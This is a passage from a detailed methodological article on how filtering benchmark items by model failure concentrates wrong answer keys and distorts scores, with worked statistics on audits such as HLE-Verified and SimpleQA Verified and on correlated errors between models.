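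The point about the old paper is a good reason to use more than one reviewer. The argument from laboratory experience is a less convincing defence of the key. An answer that only its author can confirm may well be right, but nobody else can audit it. The organisers' more general audits also sent disputes back to the original authors, who had a stake in their questions, until everyone agreed. That makes it hard to reject an answer, so the 18% could be too low. The 25% could be too high because the procedure behind it makes rejection easy.

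The organisers estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the exam as a whole. Students from leading American universities worked through a sample of questions in full. The organisers removed or revised questions with similar faults, then repeated the exercise on a new sample. Each sample had 200 questions according to the journal article and 300 according to the preprint. A sample of 200 gives a margin of error of 5 percentage points. If 15.4% is right and models rarely match a faulty answer, a perfect model would score about 85%. The organisers plan to update a separate version, HLE-Rolling, for use when models approach that limit.

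Contributors need not have been especially careless to explain an error rate of 15.4%. Because the filter keeps nearly every faulty draft, the error rate among drafts is roughly the share of drafts kept multiplied by the error rate after filtering. That share was between 19% and 56%, depending on how often contributors revised their questions, so an error rate of 3% to 9% among drafts would be enough to produce 15.4% after filtering. The actual rate among drafts was probably somewhat higher, since reviewers presumably removed some faulty questions later.

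### HLE-Verified and the size of the repair

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), comes from a team at Alibaba and covers all 2,500 public questions. In the first stage, outside experts assessed each question, its answer and its rationale (the contributor's worked solution). Several models also made eight attempts at each question, and internal experts then decided whether it could stay unchanged. In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs for faulty questions, models proposed others, and internal experts chose among the proposals or combined them.

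The reviewers judged 668 questions sound as published (27%), revised 1,143 (46%) and classed 689 as uncertain (28%). "Uncertain" means that they couldn't decide, often because they lacked the right specialist or because the answer rested on an unstated convention. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where reviewers could check repairs most objectively. Many questions in engineering and the humanities therefore ended up as uncertain, which is little evidence of whether their answers are right.

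The 46% includes revisions that changed only the rationale, so it is not the share of gold answers that were wrong. Those revisions don't affect scores, because the model receives only the question and the grader uses only the final answer. Zhai and colleagues exclude them when they compare scores on revised questions.

Judging by the scores, about a quarter of the text-only questions had a meaningful change to the question or answer. Unchanged questions should add nothing to the overall gain apart from random variation, so dividing the overall gain by the gain on changed questions should give the share that changed. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the changed questions, which gives 26%. The result is also 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two.

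That is well above the organisers' 15.4%. The difference may come partly from a wider definition of a fault. In computer science, 95% of the defects in question wording were errors of notation or terminology that changed the meaning, and a reader who could guess the intended meaning might not have flagged them. Most faults in the answers were more serious. In every subject, the most common fault was a plainly incorrect answer, which made up from about 70% of answer faults in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine.

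One faulty question concerned speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A draft model proposes the next word, and the target model accepts it with probability

min(1, P_target / P_draft)

where each P is the probability that the model in question assigns to the word. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The official answer was that it is less than 1, because different calculations on a graphics chip produce slightly different numbers. That can happen in practice, but the question was about the algorithm. A model that understood the algorithm and applied the formula would have failed.

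The effect on scores was large. The table gives the results for text-only questions, averaged over five runs. The last column is calculated from the others, assuming that 26% of the questions changed.

| Model | Original exam | HLE-Verified | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after | Other questions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
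| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

Overall scores rose by about 8 to 12 points. The models had matched the original answers to the changed questions 8% to 20% of the time, far more often than the 2% in the example above. Some of those matches would have been on questions where the answer was right and only the wording needed repair. The choice of m noticeably changes the correction. For GPT-5.2, the actual rate of 14.4% gives a score of 40% on the other questions, while 2% would have given 44%.

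### Did the models' answers influence the repairs?

The repaired questions look surprisingly easy for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 scores about 24% on the unchanged questions and 43% on the repaired ones, while Gemini 3 Pro scores about the same on both. The gap between them is 24 points on the unchanged questions and only 6 on the repaired ones.

One explanation is that the failure filter could admit easy questions with wrong gold answers as well as hard questions. Once those answers are corrected, weaker models can solve many of the easy questions too.

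The repair process offers another explanation. According to the instructions published by Zhai and colleagues, the model that proposed repairs was given earlier models' responses to the question. Experts made the final choice, but they may have found it hard to ignore a plausible answer that several models agreed on. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, crowdworkers moved their labels towards a model's suggestions. If the repaired answers moved towards the models' usual answers in the same way, every model would score higher, including the weak ones.

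Both explanations predict the pattern in the table. The unchanged questions also include the uncertain ones, which lower the scores in the last column if many of them have wrong gold answers.

Some inflation would not overturn the main result. GPT-5.2 matches 52.5% of the repaired answers, and these matches add about 13.7 points to its overall score. If a fifth of these matches were model mistakes that the experts had adopted, its overall gain would be about 7 points instead of 10. Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max, also shows no sign of having benefited more than others. It gained 8.2 points, less than four of the other six models.

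New experts could test the models' influence directly by solving a random sample of the changed questions without seeing the original answers, the repaired answers or any model's response. If they agreed with the repairs equally often whether models had supported the repaired answer or a different one, the models' influence would have been small.

### SimpleQA Verified: cleaning and filtering again

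For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas and colleagues cleaned the original SimpleQA questions and then filtered them for difficulty again. They published Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after every step, which separates the effect of cleaning from the effect of filtering. The score is F1, which here combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share correct among those the model tried to answer. Gemini tried nearly all of them, so its F1 score is almost the same as its accuracy.

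| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
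| Remove questions that all three panel models answered correctly | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The original set was repetitive. For instance, 119 questions were about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. When Haas and colleagues chose among questions from the same source, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all failed. They used the same three models to choose among near-duplicates and to balance the topics. They therefore applied the failure filter well before the last step, and before anyone had rechecked the answers.

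By the arithmetic above, preferring questions that all three models had failed should have raised the share of faulty questions. Haas and colleagues then compared each gold answer with its sources and with answers from models that could search the web. They removed 145 of the 1,218 questions, or 12%, and corrected others. Wei and colleagues had estimated that about 3% of the original set was faulty. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because conflicting sources are a broader reason for removal than an error noticed by a third annotator. Still, part of the difference probably comes from the preference for questions the models had failed.

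Removing or correcting these questions raised Gemini's score from 54.0 to 56.5. Loosening the grading of numerical answers raised it further, to 58.4. For example, the gold answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282. Under the old rules, an answer of 8,333 was marked wrong. The new key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, a margin of about 1%. Counts below about 50 must still match exactly. So 1.9 of the 4.4 points Gemini gained came from fairer grading, not from repairing wrong answers.

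To leave future models more room to improve, Haas and colleagues then removed 73 questions that all three panel models had answered correctly. Gemini's score fell from 58.4% to 55.6% because it had answered about 71 of those 73 correctly. Its total went from about 627 correct answers out of 1,073 to 556 out of 1,000.

The first and last scores, 55.1 and 55.6, are close because the cleaning made the questions easier to pass and the new filter then made them harder by nearly as much. Doing the cleaning first also helped, since most of the faults were gone before the last step, and removing only 7% of the questions could hardly concentrate the remaining faults.

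Models with access to tools score almost perfectly on the finished benchmark, which suggests that few of its answers are plainly wrong. But this test can miss some errors, because a model with a search engine may find the same mistaken web page as the original annotators.

Not every model's score fell. GPT-4o, which was on the filter panel, scored 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the successors to the panel's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost 4.0 and 4.4 points. These were the only statistically significant falls. OpenAI's o4-mini gained a statistically significant 2.9 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite, which are related to the panel's Gemini 2.0 Flash, changed by +0.5, −1.4 and −0.4. So a model's score doesn't always fall when the panel includes a model from its family, and the new mix of topics may explain some of the changes.

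### Finding faulty items from the models' responses

Although this concentration spoils a benchmark, it can help an auditor find wrong gold answers. In the pool of 1,000 with the 97% model, a person who reviewed only the 58 failures would find 29 of the 30 faulty items. A random check of 58 items would find about two on average.

McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used this method before they compared 15 models on statistics exams. They flagged every multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered correctly, then checked it against the original exam. In a high-school exam with 25 such questions, two of the official answers were wrong. One question asked students to match three sampling methods to descriptions, and the answer key had two of them swapped.

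The other flagged questions had correct keys. Some were hard, some depended on an image, and some needed a result from an earlier question that the models hadn't seen. A builder who kept only the questions nearly every model failed would have called all of these difficult.

The same approach is useful for easy benchmarks on which models score near the maximum. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) introduced the term "platinum benchmark" for a test carefully revised to remove wrong labels and ambiguity. It revised questions from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that frontier models still failed some elementary tasks. On the original versions, those failures were hard to tell apart from errors in the answer key.

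Looking at which models fail can also help identify a wrong gold answer. If whoever wrote the key to the library question had overlooked Boxing Day and given 26 December, strong models that answered 27 December would fail, while weaker ones that answered 26 December would pass. With a correct key, we would expect the stronger models to do better.

The item–total correlation measures this pattern by comparing the models' results on one question, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, with their total scores. Suppose five models score 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 on the whole test. If the top three pass a question and the bottom two fail it, the correlation is +0.87. If the top three fail and the bottom two pass, it is −0.87, which is a reason to check the answer key.

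*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this measure together with two that compare pairs of questions. The tetrachoric correlation estimates how closely pass-or-fail results on two questions are related. The scalability coefficient measures how often models pass the harder of two questions while failing the easier one, compared with chance. If a benchmark measures one ability, and a model's results on different questions are otherwise independent, none of these measures should be negative. The method ranks questions by how badly they break this rule, and experts review the worst first.

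The researchers tried the method on nine benchmarks and had experts examine the 50 highest-ranked questions in each. They report in an article for the Stanford AI Lab that 42 of the 50 (84%) were faulty on the benchmark where the method worked best. GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, has 88 known faulty questions out of 997, so a random sample of 50 would contain four or five. No single measure found all the faulty questions, and the three measures tended to flag different ones.

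In GSM8K, revising the faulty questions moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second-highest. Many of the faults were in the grading, such as a grader that could reject "$4.00" when the answer key had "4". A fault like this can repeatedly lower one model's score because of its style, whereas a wrong gold answer usually affects most good models alike.

The same researchers also had a model, OpenAI's o1, do a first review. Given the question, the gold answer and several models' responses, o1 classified each question as valid, ambiguous, badly graded or having a wrong gold answer. On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, people found about 30 faulty ones, and 98% of the questions that o1 flagged were faulty. But about 28 of the 30 were grading problems, and only one was ambiguous and one had a wrong gold answer. The result is good evidence that a model can spot grading mistakes, but one wrong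 gold answer is too few to show much about whether it can spot those.

To find a wrong answer key, the reviewing model usually needs to be able to solve the question. The researchers recommend this method for finding wrong keys and ambiguous questions when frontier models already score almost perfectly. On a benchmark made of questions that such models fail, the reviewing model may repeat their mistakes.

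Human reviewers can catch faults that the reviewing model and a non-specialist would both miss. In ThaiExam, a set of Thai school and professional exam questions, a native speaker found that scanning software had confused the Thai numerals for seven and three. Other questions depended on Thai social norms and had no single logical answer.

Response patterns also contain less information on very hard benchmarks. If every model fails a question, the results don't vary, so the item–total correlation is undefined. The Stanford AIMS Lab has collected results for 19 models on 1,792 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but only 39% of the model–question pairs have a result, an average of about seven models per question. With so few results, changing one can turn a positive correlation into a negative one. The correlation can also wrongly flag a sound question, because a weaker model with unusual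 training in a small field could pass a question that stronger models fail.

When every model fails a question, comparing their answers can help show why. If five models give five different answers, the question is probably hard or vague. If they all give the same answer and it differs from the gold answer, the gold answer is worth rechecking, especially when the models' answer is a number or a name that they would be unlikely to agree on by chance.

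When models agree on an answer that differs from the gold answer, how strongly this suggests that the gold answer is wrong depends on how often models share mistakes. Suppose 20% of the gold answers are wrong, and three models all give the same alternative answer on half of the questions with wrong gold answers and 5% of the questions with correct ones. Their agreement then raises the probability that the gold answer is wrong from 20% to 71%. If they instead share a mistake on 20% of the questions with correct gold answers, the probability rises only to 38%.

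The models' stated confidence may help to separate wrong keys from badly written questions. On the changed questions in *HLE-Verified*, Zhai and colleagues measured the gap between how confident the models were and how often they matched the key. For GPT-5.2, repairing the questions and answers cut this calibration error from 63 to 28, which suggests that it had often been confident in answers that the old key marked wrong. When the question was badly worded, the models had been 2 to 11 percentage points less confident before the repair. If models confidently agree on an answer that the key marks wrong, this therefore suggests an error in the key. Lower confidence suggests a problem with the question, but a difference of a few points is too small to identify a faulty question without a person reading it.

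## What the reference model's low score means

Suppose a reference model answers 800 of 1,000 candidate items correctly, and the builder keeps the other 200. The model's pass rate on those 200 is 0% on the attempts used to select them. It would also be 0% if the model had answered 100 or 990 of the 1,000 correctly, because the builder keeps only the items the model failed.

Statisticians call this selection on the outcome, because the builder chooses the items by the result that the benchmark is supposed to measure. The model gets zero under this rule whatever its ability, just as an expert would get zero on a test made of questions they had missed. The share of items kept does depend on ability. It is 20% for the model with 800 correct answers, 90% for the one with 100 and 1% for the one with 990.

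*Beat the AI* (Bartolo et al., 2020) describes three tests built this way, each with a different reference model. Crowdworkers wrote questions about a short passage until the model got one wrong. All three models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer to 0.0% of the questions in their own tests. But the workers beat BiDAF, the weakest, 59% of the time and RoBERTa, the strongest, 44% of the time. Even that 44% comes from people who were trying to cause errors, and on SQuAD, an ordinary test of the same kind, RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer 87% of the time.

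### Trying the same items again

The reference model's score of zero holds only for the attempts used to filter the items. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change from one run to the next. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had to reject 30 flawed versions of engineering problems. It rejected 23 in the first run, 26 in the second and 29 in the third. Suppose a builder had made a benchmark from the seven it missed in the first run. The same model would have scored 0% on that benchmark in the first run and at least 86% (six of seven) in the third, when it missed only one of the 30.

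How far a score rises on a fresh run depends on how the model's errors are spread over the pool. Suppose the model's accuracy on the pool is 80%. If it has an 80% chance of passing each item, it failed the kept items by chance and should pass 80% of them next time. If it always passes 80% of the items and never passes the rest, it will fail every kept item again.

Real pools fall somewhere in between. To describe them, give each item its own probability p that the model passes it on one attempt, and suppose that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with a height proportional to

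p^(a − 1) · (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The average of p is a/(a + b). If a and b are large, the model's chances are similar on all items. If both are below 1, most items are either nearly certain passes or nearly certain failures.

Now suppose the builder keeps an item only if k independent attempts all fail. An item with success probability p survives with probability (1 − p)^k. Multiplying the curve by this factor gives another Beta distribution, with b + k in place of b. The expected pass rate on a fresh run is therefore

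a / (a + b + k)

The table applies this to two pools of 1,000 items. The model's average accuracy is 80% on both.

| | Beta(4, 1) | Beta(0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Items left after one failure | 200 | 200 |
| Expected pass rate on a fresh run | 67% | 40% |
| Items left after eight failures | 2 | 41 |
| Expected pass rate on a fresh run | 31% | 9% |

In the first pool, the model's chance of passing is above 50% on 94% of the items, so most of its failures are on items it usually passes. In the second, its chance of passing is above 95% on about half of the items but below 50% on 17% of them. Those 17% account for most of its failures, and it will probably fail many of them again.

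After a single attempt, the kept share is 20% in both pools, so it gives the average accuracy but not how accuracy varies across items. A second run on the 200 kept items would distinguish the pools, because the model should pass about 133 of them in one pool and 80 in the other.

Adding attempts to the filter lowers the expected score in both pools, but eight attempts would leave 41 items from the second pool and almost none from the first. If a strict filter leaves very few items, the reference model may make scattered slips and have no large area of weakness.

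The formula also works for a filter that allows some successes. If an item has s successes in n attempts, the expected pass rate on a fresh run is (a + s)/(a + b + n). DRBencher keeps a question that the model has answered correctly in four of ten attempts. The model should pass such a question 53% of the time with the first pool's parameters and 44% with the second pool's, both above the recorded 40%.

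### How well the Beta model fits

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that success rates vary this much between items. It analysed repeated attempts by Pythia, a family of small language models, at 128 mathematics problems. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts. But the average success rate across problems improved much more slowly, because it included problems that the models almost never solved, which are the kind a strict failure filter selects.

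An ordinary Beta distribution didn't fit those data well, because Pythia's success rate on even its best problems was often no higher than 1% or 10%. Schaeffer and colleagues had to use a similar curve with a lower maximum. The ordinary version is more plausible for a model that finds many of the candidate items easy, but a builder should still check the fit.

To estimate a and b, the builder runs the model several times on each item in the unfiltered pool and counts the successes. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the values that make those counts most probable. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) builds on this method with ten samples per question. Estimating a and b from the kept items alone would not work, because the model failed every recorded attempt on them.

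The calculation also assumes that attempts at the same item are independent. If a model searches the web and finds the same misleading page each time, eight failures may contain little more information than one. The fresh score would then be nearer to the one-failure figure in the table, if the next search returned something different.

### Why a higher score may not be progress

When people select cases for an extreme result that was partly due to chance, the next result tends to be closer to the average (regression to the mean). In the pool with Beta(0.8, 0.2), the reference model should pass 80 of the 200 kept items on a fresh run. It should also fail 80 of the 800 discarded items, since its expected pass rate on items it has passed once is 90%. The gains and losses cancel out, so its accuracy on the whole pool is still 80%. But the finished benchmark includes only the kept items, so its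 users see the 80 gains and not the losses.

A developer could easily misread the reference model's low score. Suppose a team gives the model a new prompt, and its benchmark score rises from the recorded zero to 40%. To find out whether the prompt helped, the team has to rerun the model with the old prompt. If that also gives about 40%, the new prompt made no difference.

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this mistake. They gave Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, 128 attempts at each of 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, then repeated the test without training the model in between. The model never solved 25 of the problems in the first test, but it solved seven of those at least once in the second. A researcher who counted newly solved problems would report a gain on 28% of the problems the model had seemed unable to solve.

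Each of the seven gains was a single correct answer in 128 attempts, so the average pass rate on the 25 problems rose only from zero to 0.2%. The size of the apparent gain from regression to the mean depends on the measure as well as on the filter. A count of items that a model has ever solved is especially sensitive, because one lucky answer can change it.

Even a long run of failures doesn't prove that a model can't solve an item. After 128 failures in a row, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of success is below about 2.3% per attempt. After ten failures, the limit is 26%. SEAL-0, whose builders used 10 to 15 attempts, could therefore contain questions that a reference model answers correctly one time in five.

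Turning off random sampling reduces the variation but does not remove it. Xu, Yan and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B twice on 200 problems at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model always choose the most probable next word. Sixteen verdicts changed when they sent 64 requests at a time, because processing requests in batches can slightly alter the calculations, and four changed when they sent one request at a time.

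The models in *Beat the AI* are of an older type that answers by selecting a stretch of the passage, without random sampling. To see how much chance had affected them, Bartolo and colleagues retrained each one on the same data with different random starting values, which should have left its ability about the same. On the test questions that the originals had all failed, the retrained BiDAF scored 12% on average, RoBERTa 16% and BERT 19%. Some of the original failures therefore depended on accidents of one training run, but most did not, since even the retrained BERT failed about four out of five of these questions.

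Leaderboards have the opposite problem. The top model's score tends to be too high because the model was probably lucky as well as good. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measures this by choosing the top models on one half of the tasks and scoring them on the other half. A benchmark builder can similarly use one set of attempts to filter items and another to score the reference model. This removes the effect of bad luck in the filtering attempts from the model's score, but the items still aren't typical of the pool, because the model really is worse at many of them.

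### Small movements on Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the paper on Humanity's Last Exam, warns that low scores are "partially by design" and that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress". In the final evaluation, four of the reference models scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1), with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 4.1%.

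The organisers attribute these scores to noise in the models' answers and to lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. Two changes in procedure may also have contributed. Human reviewers helped contributors refine their questions after the filter, and o3-mini, not GPT-4o, graded the final answers. All of these could have affected the scores even if none of the four models had improved.

A newer model's score of 6% would therefore be weak evidence of progress over Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 4.1%. The published margins of error, about one point, cover only sampling error. They don't account for the filter, which removed questions because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered them correctly but removed none because of the newer model's answers. GPT-5's 25.3% is stronger evidence, because it is three times the highest score any reference model achieved on a second try.

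We can't infer from the fresh scores how the reference models would have done on the original pool either. Suppose, for simplicity, that a question was kept whenever o1 failed it once. The expected fresh score would match o1's 8% if its chance of answering each question correctly followed a Beta(1, 10.5) distribution across the original pool, but also if it followed Beta(0.089, 0.022). Its average accuracy on the original pool would be 9% in the first case, where nearly all questions are hard for it, and 80% in the second, where most are easy and it nearly always fails the rest.

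The published counts of 70,000 attempts and 13,000 submissions also can't be used to calculate the missing accuracy. The attempts include repeated tries at revised questions, and even without those, the counts would not be enough because the filter combined the results of several models.

If the attempts had been 70,000 different short-answer questions, 81% of them would have been solved by at least one model. Six models could produce this result if each answered 24% correctly and their successes were independent, if each answered 81% correctly and they all solved the same questions, or if one answered 81% correctly and the other five solved nothing. To let readers calculate each model's accuracy, the organisers would have to publish its results on every attempt, including those on questions that never went forward, and link the different versions of each question.

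### Recovering accuracy on the pool

Builders can avoid most of this uncertainty if they plan for it before filtering. The easiest step is to publish the share of the pool that the filter kept. With one reference model and one attempt per item, the model's accuracy on the pool is 1 minus that share. With several models or attempts, the builder should publish each model's total correct answers on the whole pool. Running the filter already produces these figures. The figures measure agreement with the provisional gold answers, some of which are wrong, and cover only the reference models.

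A random sample from the unfiltered pool can be used to score any model, including later ones. The builder sets the sample aside before filtering and has people check its answers as they do for the rest. With 300 items and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300), or 2.3 percentage points. However, people have to check many easy items that will not be in the hard benchmark.

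Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) published something close to such a comparison in *TruthfulQA*. Their benchmark contains questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They tested their first questions on GPT-3 and dropped those that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. GPT-3's average truth score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.209 on all 817 questions and 0.284 on the untested ones. Its average on the filtered questions must therefore have been about 0.144, about half its average on the untested ones.

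That comparison probably understates the filter's full effect. Lin and colleagues wrote the 380 untested questions after learning what GPT-3 tended to get wrong, so these are not a random sample of their first drafts. With the prompt used in filtering, GPT-3 scored 14 points lower on the filtered questions than on the untested ones. With a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, the gap was less than two points (about 0.578 on the filtered questions and 0.595 on the untested ones). The low score on the filtered questions was therefore partly due to the original prompt.

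The builder can also keep all the failed items and add some that the model passed. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, kept all 7,787 school science questions they collected and used two simple programs to split them. One program searched the web for sentences that matched an answer, and the other measured how often words from the question and the answer appeared together. The 2,590 questions that both programs failed became the Challenge Set of a benchmark called ARC, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set.

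The two programs score close to zero on the Challenge Set, but 74% and 78% on the Easy Set. Their Easy scores are below 100% because a question counted as easy if either program answered it correctly. Since the Easy Set makes up two thirds of the questions, each program answered about half of the full collection correctly, which the Challenge scores alone don't reveal. The filter had excluded from the Challenge Set any question the first program answered correctly using its original texts. When Clark and colleagues had that program search a different set of texts, its Challenge score rose from near zero to about the level of random guessing.

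Publishing everything is practical when the questions come from existing exams with official answers. If people have to check each answer, using a sample of the passed items takes less work. Survey statisticians correct for uneven sampling with the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which *Sampling Algorithms, from Survey Sampling to Monte Carlo Methods* (2020) explains. They divide each item's result by its probability of being sampled. An item with a one in eight chance then counts eight times, because it represents itself and seven similar unsampled items.

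Suppose the builder keeps all 200 failed items and a random 100 of the 800 passed ones. On a fresh run, the model passes 80 of the 200 and 90 of the 100. Its raw score on the combined set is 170 out of 300, or 57%. The failed items have a weight of 1 and the passed ones a weight of 8, so the estimate for the pool is

(80 × 1 + 90 × 8) / 1,000 = 80%

To find the standard error, let w be the kept share, f the pass rate on the failed items and d the pass rate on the sampled passed items. If n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items in the two groups, then

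SE = √[ w² · f(1 − f)/n₁ + (1 − w)² · d(1 − d)/n₂ ]

With w = 0.2, f = 0.4, d = 0.9, n₁ = 200 and n₂ = 100, this gives 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval is therefore 75% to 85%. This interval treats the 1,000 items as a sample of the questions the same process could have produced. If the builder cares only about these 1,000 items, the error is slightly smaller.

The estimate is nearly as precise as one from 300 random items, and the combined set contains all 200 failed items, while a random set would contain about 60. Over 90% of the variance comes from the passed items, because a small sample of them represents a large part of the pool. Increasing the number of passed items from 100 to 400 would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points, whereas adding more failed items would hardly change it.

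The same weights work for any model that takes the combined test, including one released years later, but only if the builder chooses the passed items at random. If someone picks the most interesting ones, their chances of inclusion are unknown and the weights are wrong. The method also can't be used if the builder throws away every passed item, since no weight can make up for a group missing from the sample.

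People still need to check the gold answers to the passed items, since the reference model may have repeated the generator model's mistakes. The builder should also rerun the reference model on both the passed and the failed items. Its original scores of 100% and 0% on these groups give the right average but don't show how consistent its answers are.

### From the pool to real use

Accuracy on the pool describes only the items in the pool when it was measured, so the builder has to specify at which stage that was. Removing near-duplicates, unclear questions or items that may have leaked into training data can change the average difficulty. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) points out that the items left after a search for leaked ones may no longer represent the original benchmark.

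The pool may also not resemble the questions people ask in practice. ARC's questions come from school exams, and *TruthfulQA* targets topics on which people hold false beliefs. In the invented date test, a program combined countries and situations from a list, so the mix of questions reflects that list.

Suppose 10% of the date questions concern visas, and a model answers 40% of those correctly and 84% of the others. Its accuracy on the pool is about 80%. If 60% of users' questions are about visas, its accuracy in use would be about 58%, even if the questions within each group were perfectly realistic. The builder could correct for this by weighting each group by its share of real use, but that requires records of what users ask.

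## How other models score, and whether rankings hold

Most published comparisons use only the items that the filter kept. On those items, a held-out model's score depends on its accuracy and on how many of the reference model's failures it shares.

Suppose model A fails 20 of 100 items and the builder keeps those 20 as the benchmark. Model B also fails 20 of the 100, including 12 that A failed, so it passes 8 of the benchmark's 20 items and scores 40%. Model C fails 30 of the 100 but shares only 10 of those failures with A, so it scores 50%. B beats C 80% to 70% on the full pool but loses 40% to 50% on the benchmark.

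Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula that makes the overlap explicit. They apply it to false claims that two models both accept, but it holds for any pass-or-fail results. If A fails a share p₁ of the items and B fails a share p₂, the share that both fail is

q = p₁p₂ + ρ √[ p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂) ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both models fail exactly the same items. B's score on the items that A failed is 1 − q/p₁. In the example, ρ is 0.50 for A and B but only 0.22 for A and C.

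If both models have accuracy x on the pool, B's score simplifies to x(1 − ρ). A held-out model with 80% accuracy would score 40% if ρ were 0.5. If its errors were unrelated to the reference model's, it would score 80%, the same as on the unfiltered pool. The formula also applies to a fresh run of the reference model, where ρ is the correlation between that model's runs.

Differences in correlation matter more when the reference model is strong. For a held-out model with 80% accuracy, an increase of 0.1 in ρ lowers the score by 8 points if the reference model fails 20% of the pool, and by 17 points if it fails 5%. Two equally accurate models can then get very different scores because one resembles the reference model more.

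### How far current models' errors overlap

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured error correlations in large pools of recent models. The average pairwise correlation was 0.53 for 67 models on MATH-500, 0.27 for 18 models on competitive programming problems and 0.25 for 52 models on GPQA Diamond. With these correlations, if two models each had 80% accuracy, one would score 38%, 58% and 60%, respectively, on the items the other failed. The pools mix frontier models with small ones, so the correlation between two frontier models could differ from these averages.

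A model's errors overlap much more with its own errors on another attempt than with those of other models. In a separate experiment, Chen found that errors had a correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples from the best single model and 0.42 between six models of similar accuracy. If all of these models had 85% accuracy and a builder kept only the items that one of them failed on one attempt, that model would score 17% on a fresh run. Another model from the group would average about 49%, despite being equally accurate on the full pool.

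Using another company's model as the filter helps only a little. Among 15 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Chen found an average correlation of 0.40 between models from the same developer and 0.38 between models from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference among 15 open-weight models that judged true and false claims. When they read the verdicts from the models' internal activations, the correlation was 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them.

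Models that write less alike also tend to fail together less, but the association is weak. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) measured how alike 38 models write by how well pairs of their responses to open-ended prompts compress together. It compared this with joint failure on ten benchmarks, the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is. In the example, joint failure is 12 in 28 for A and B, and 10 in 40 for A and C. The average partial correlation between difference in writing and joint failure was between −0.10 and −0.20, depending on the control used for similarity of meaning.

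Some well-known results measure a different kind of overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average across 71 models on one leaderboard was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend with its own measure, which also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

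Error consistency, an older measure that Goel and colleagues build on, fits the problem better because a failure filter ignores which wrong answer a model gives. It is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each model is right or wrong. A and B are both right or both wrong on 84 items, against 68 expected by chance, so kappa is 0.50. A and C match in this way on 70 items, against 62 expected by chance, so kappa is 0.21. If strong models also increasingly fail the same items, a benchmark filtered with one of them will be harder for the others too, but agreement on wrong answers is only indirect evidence of this.

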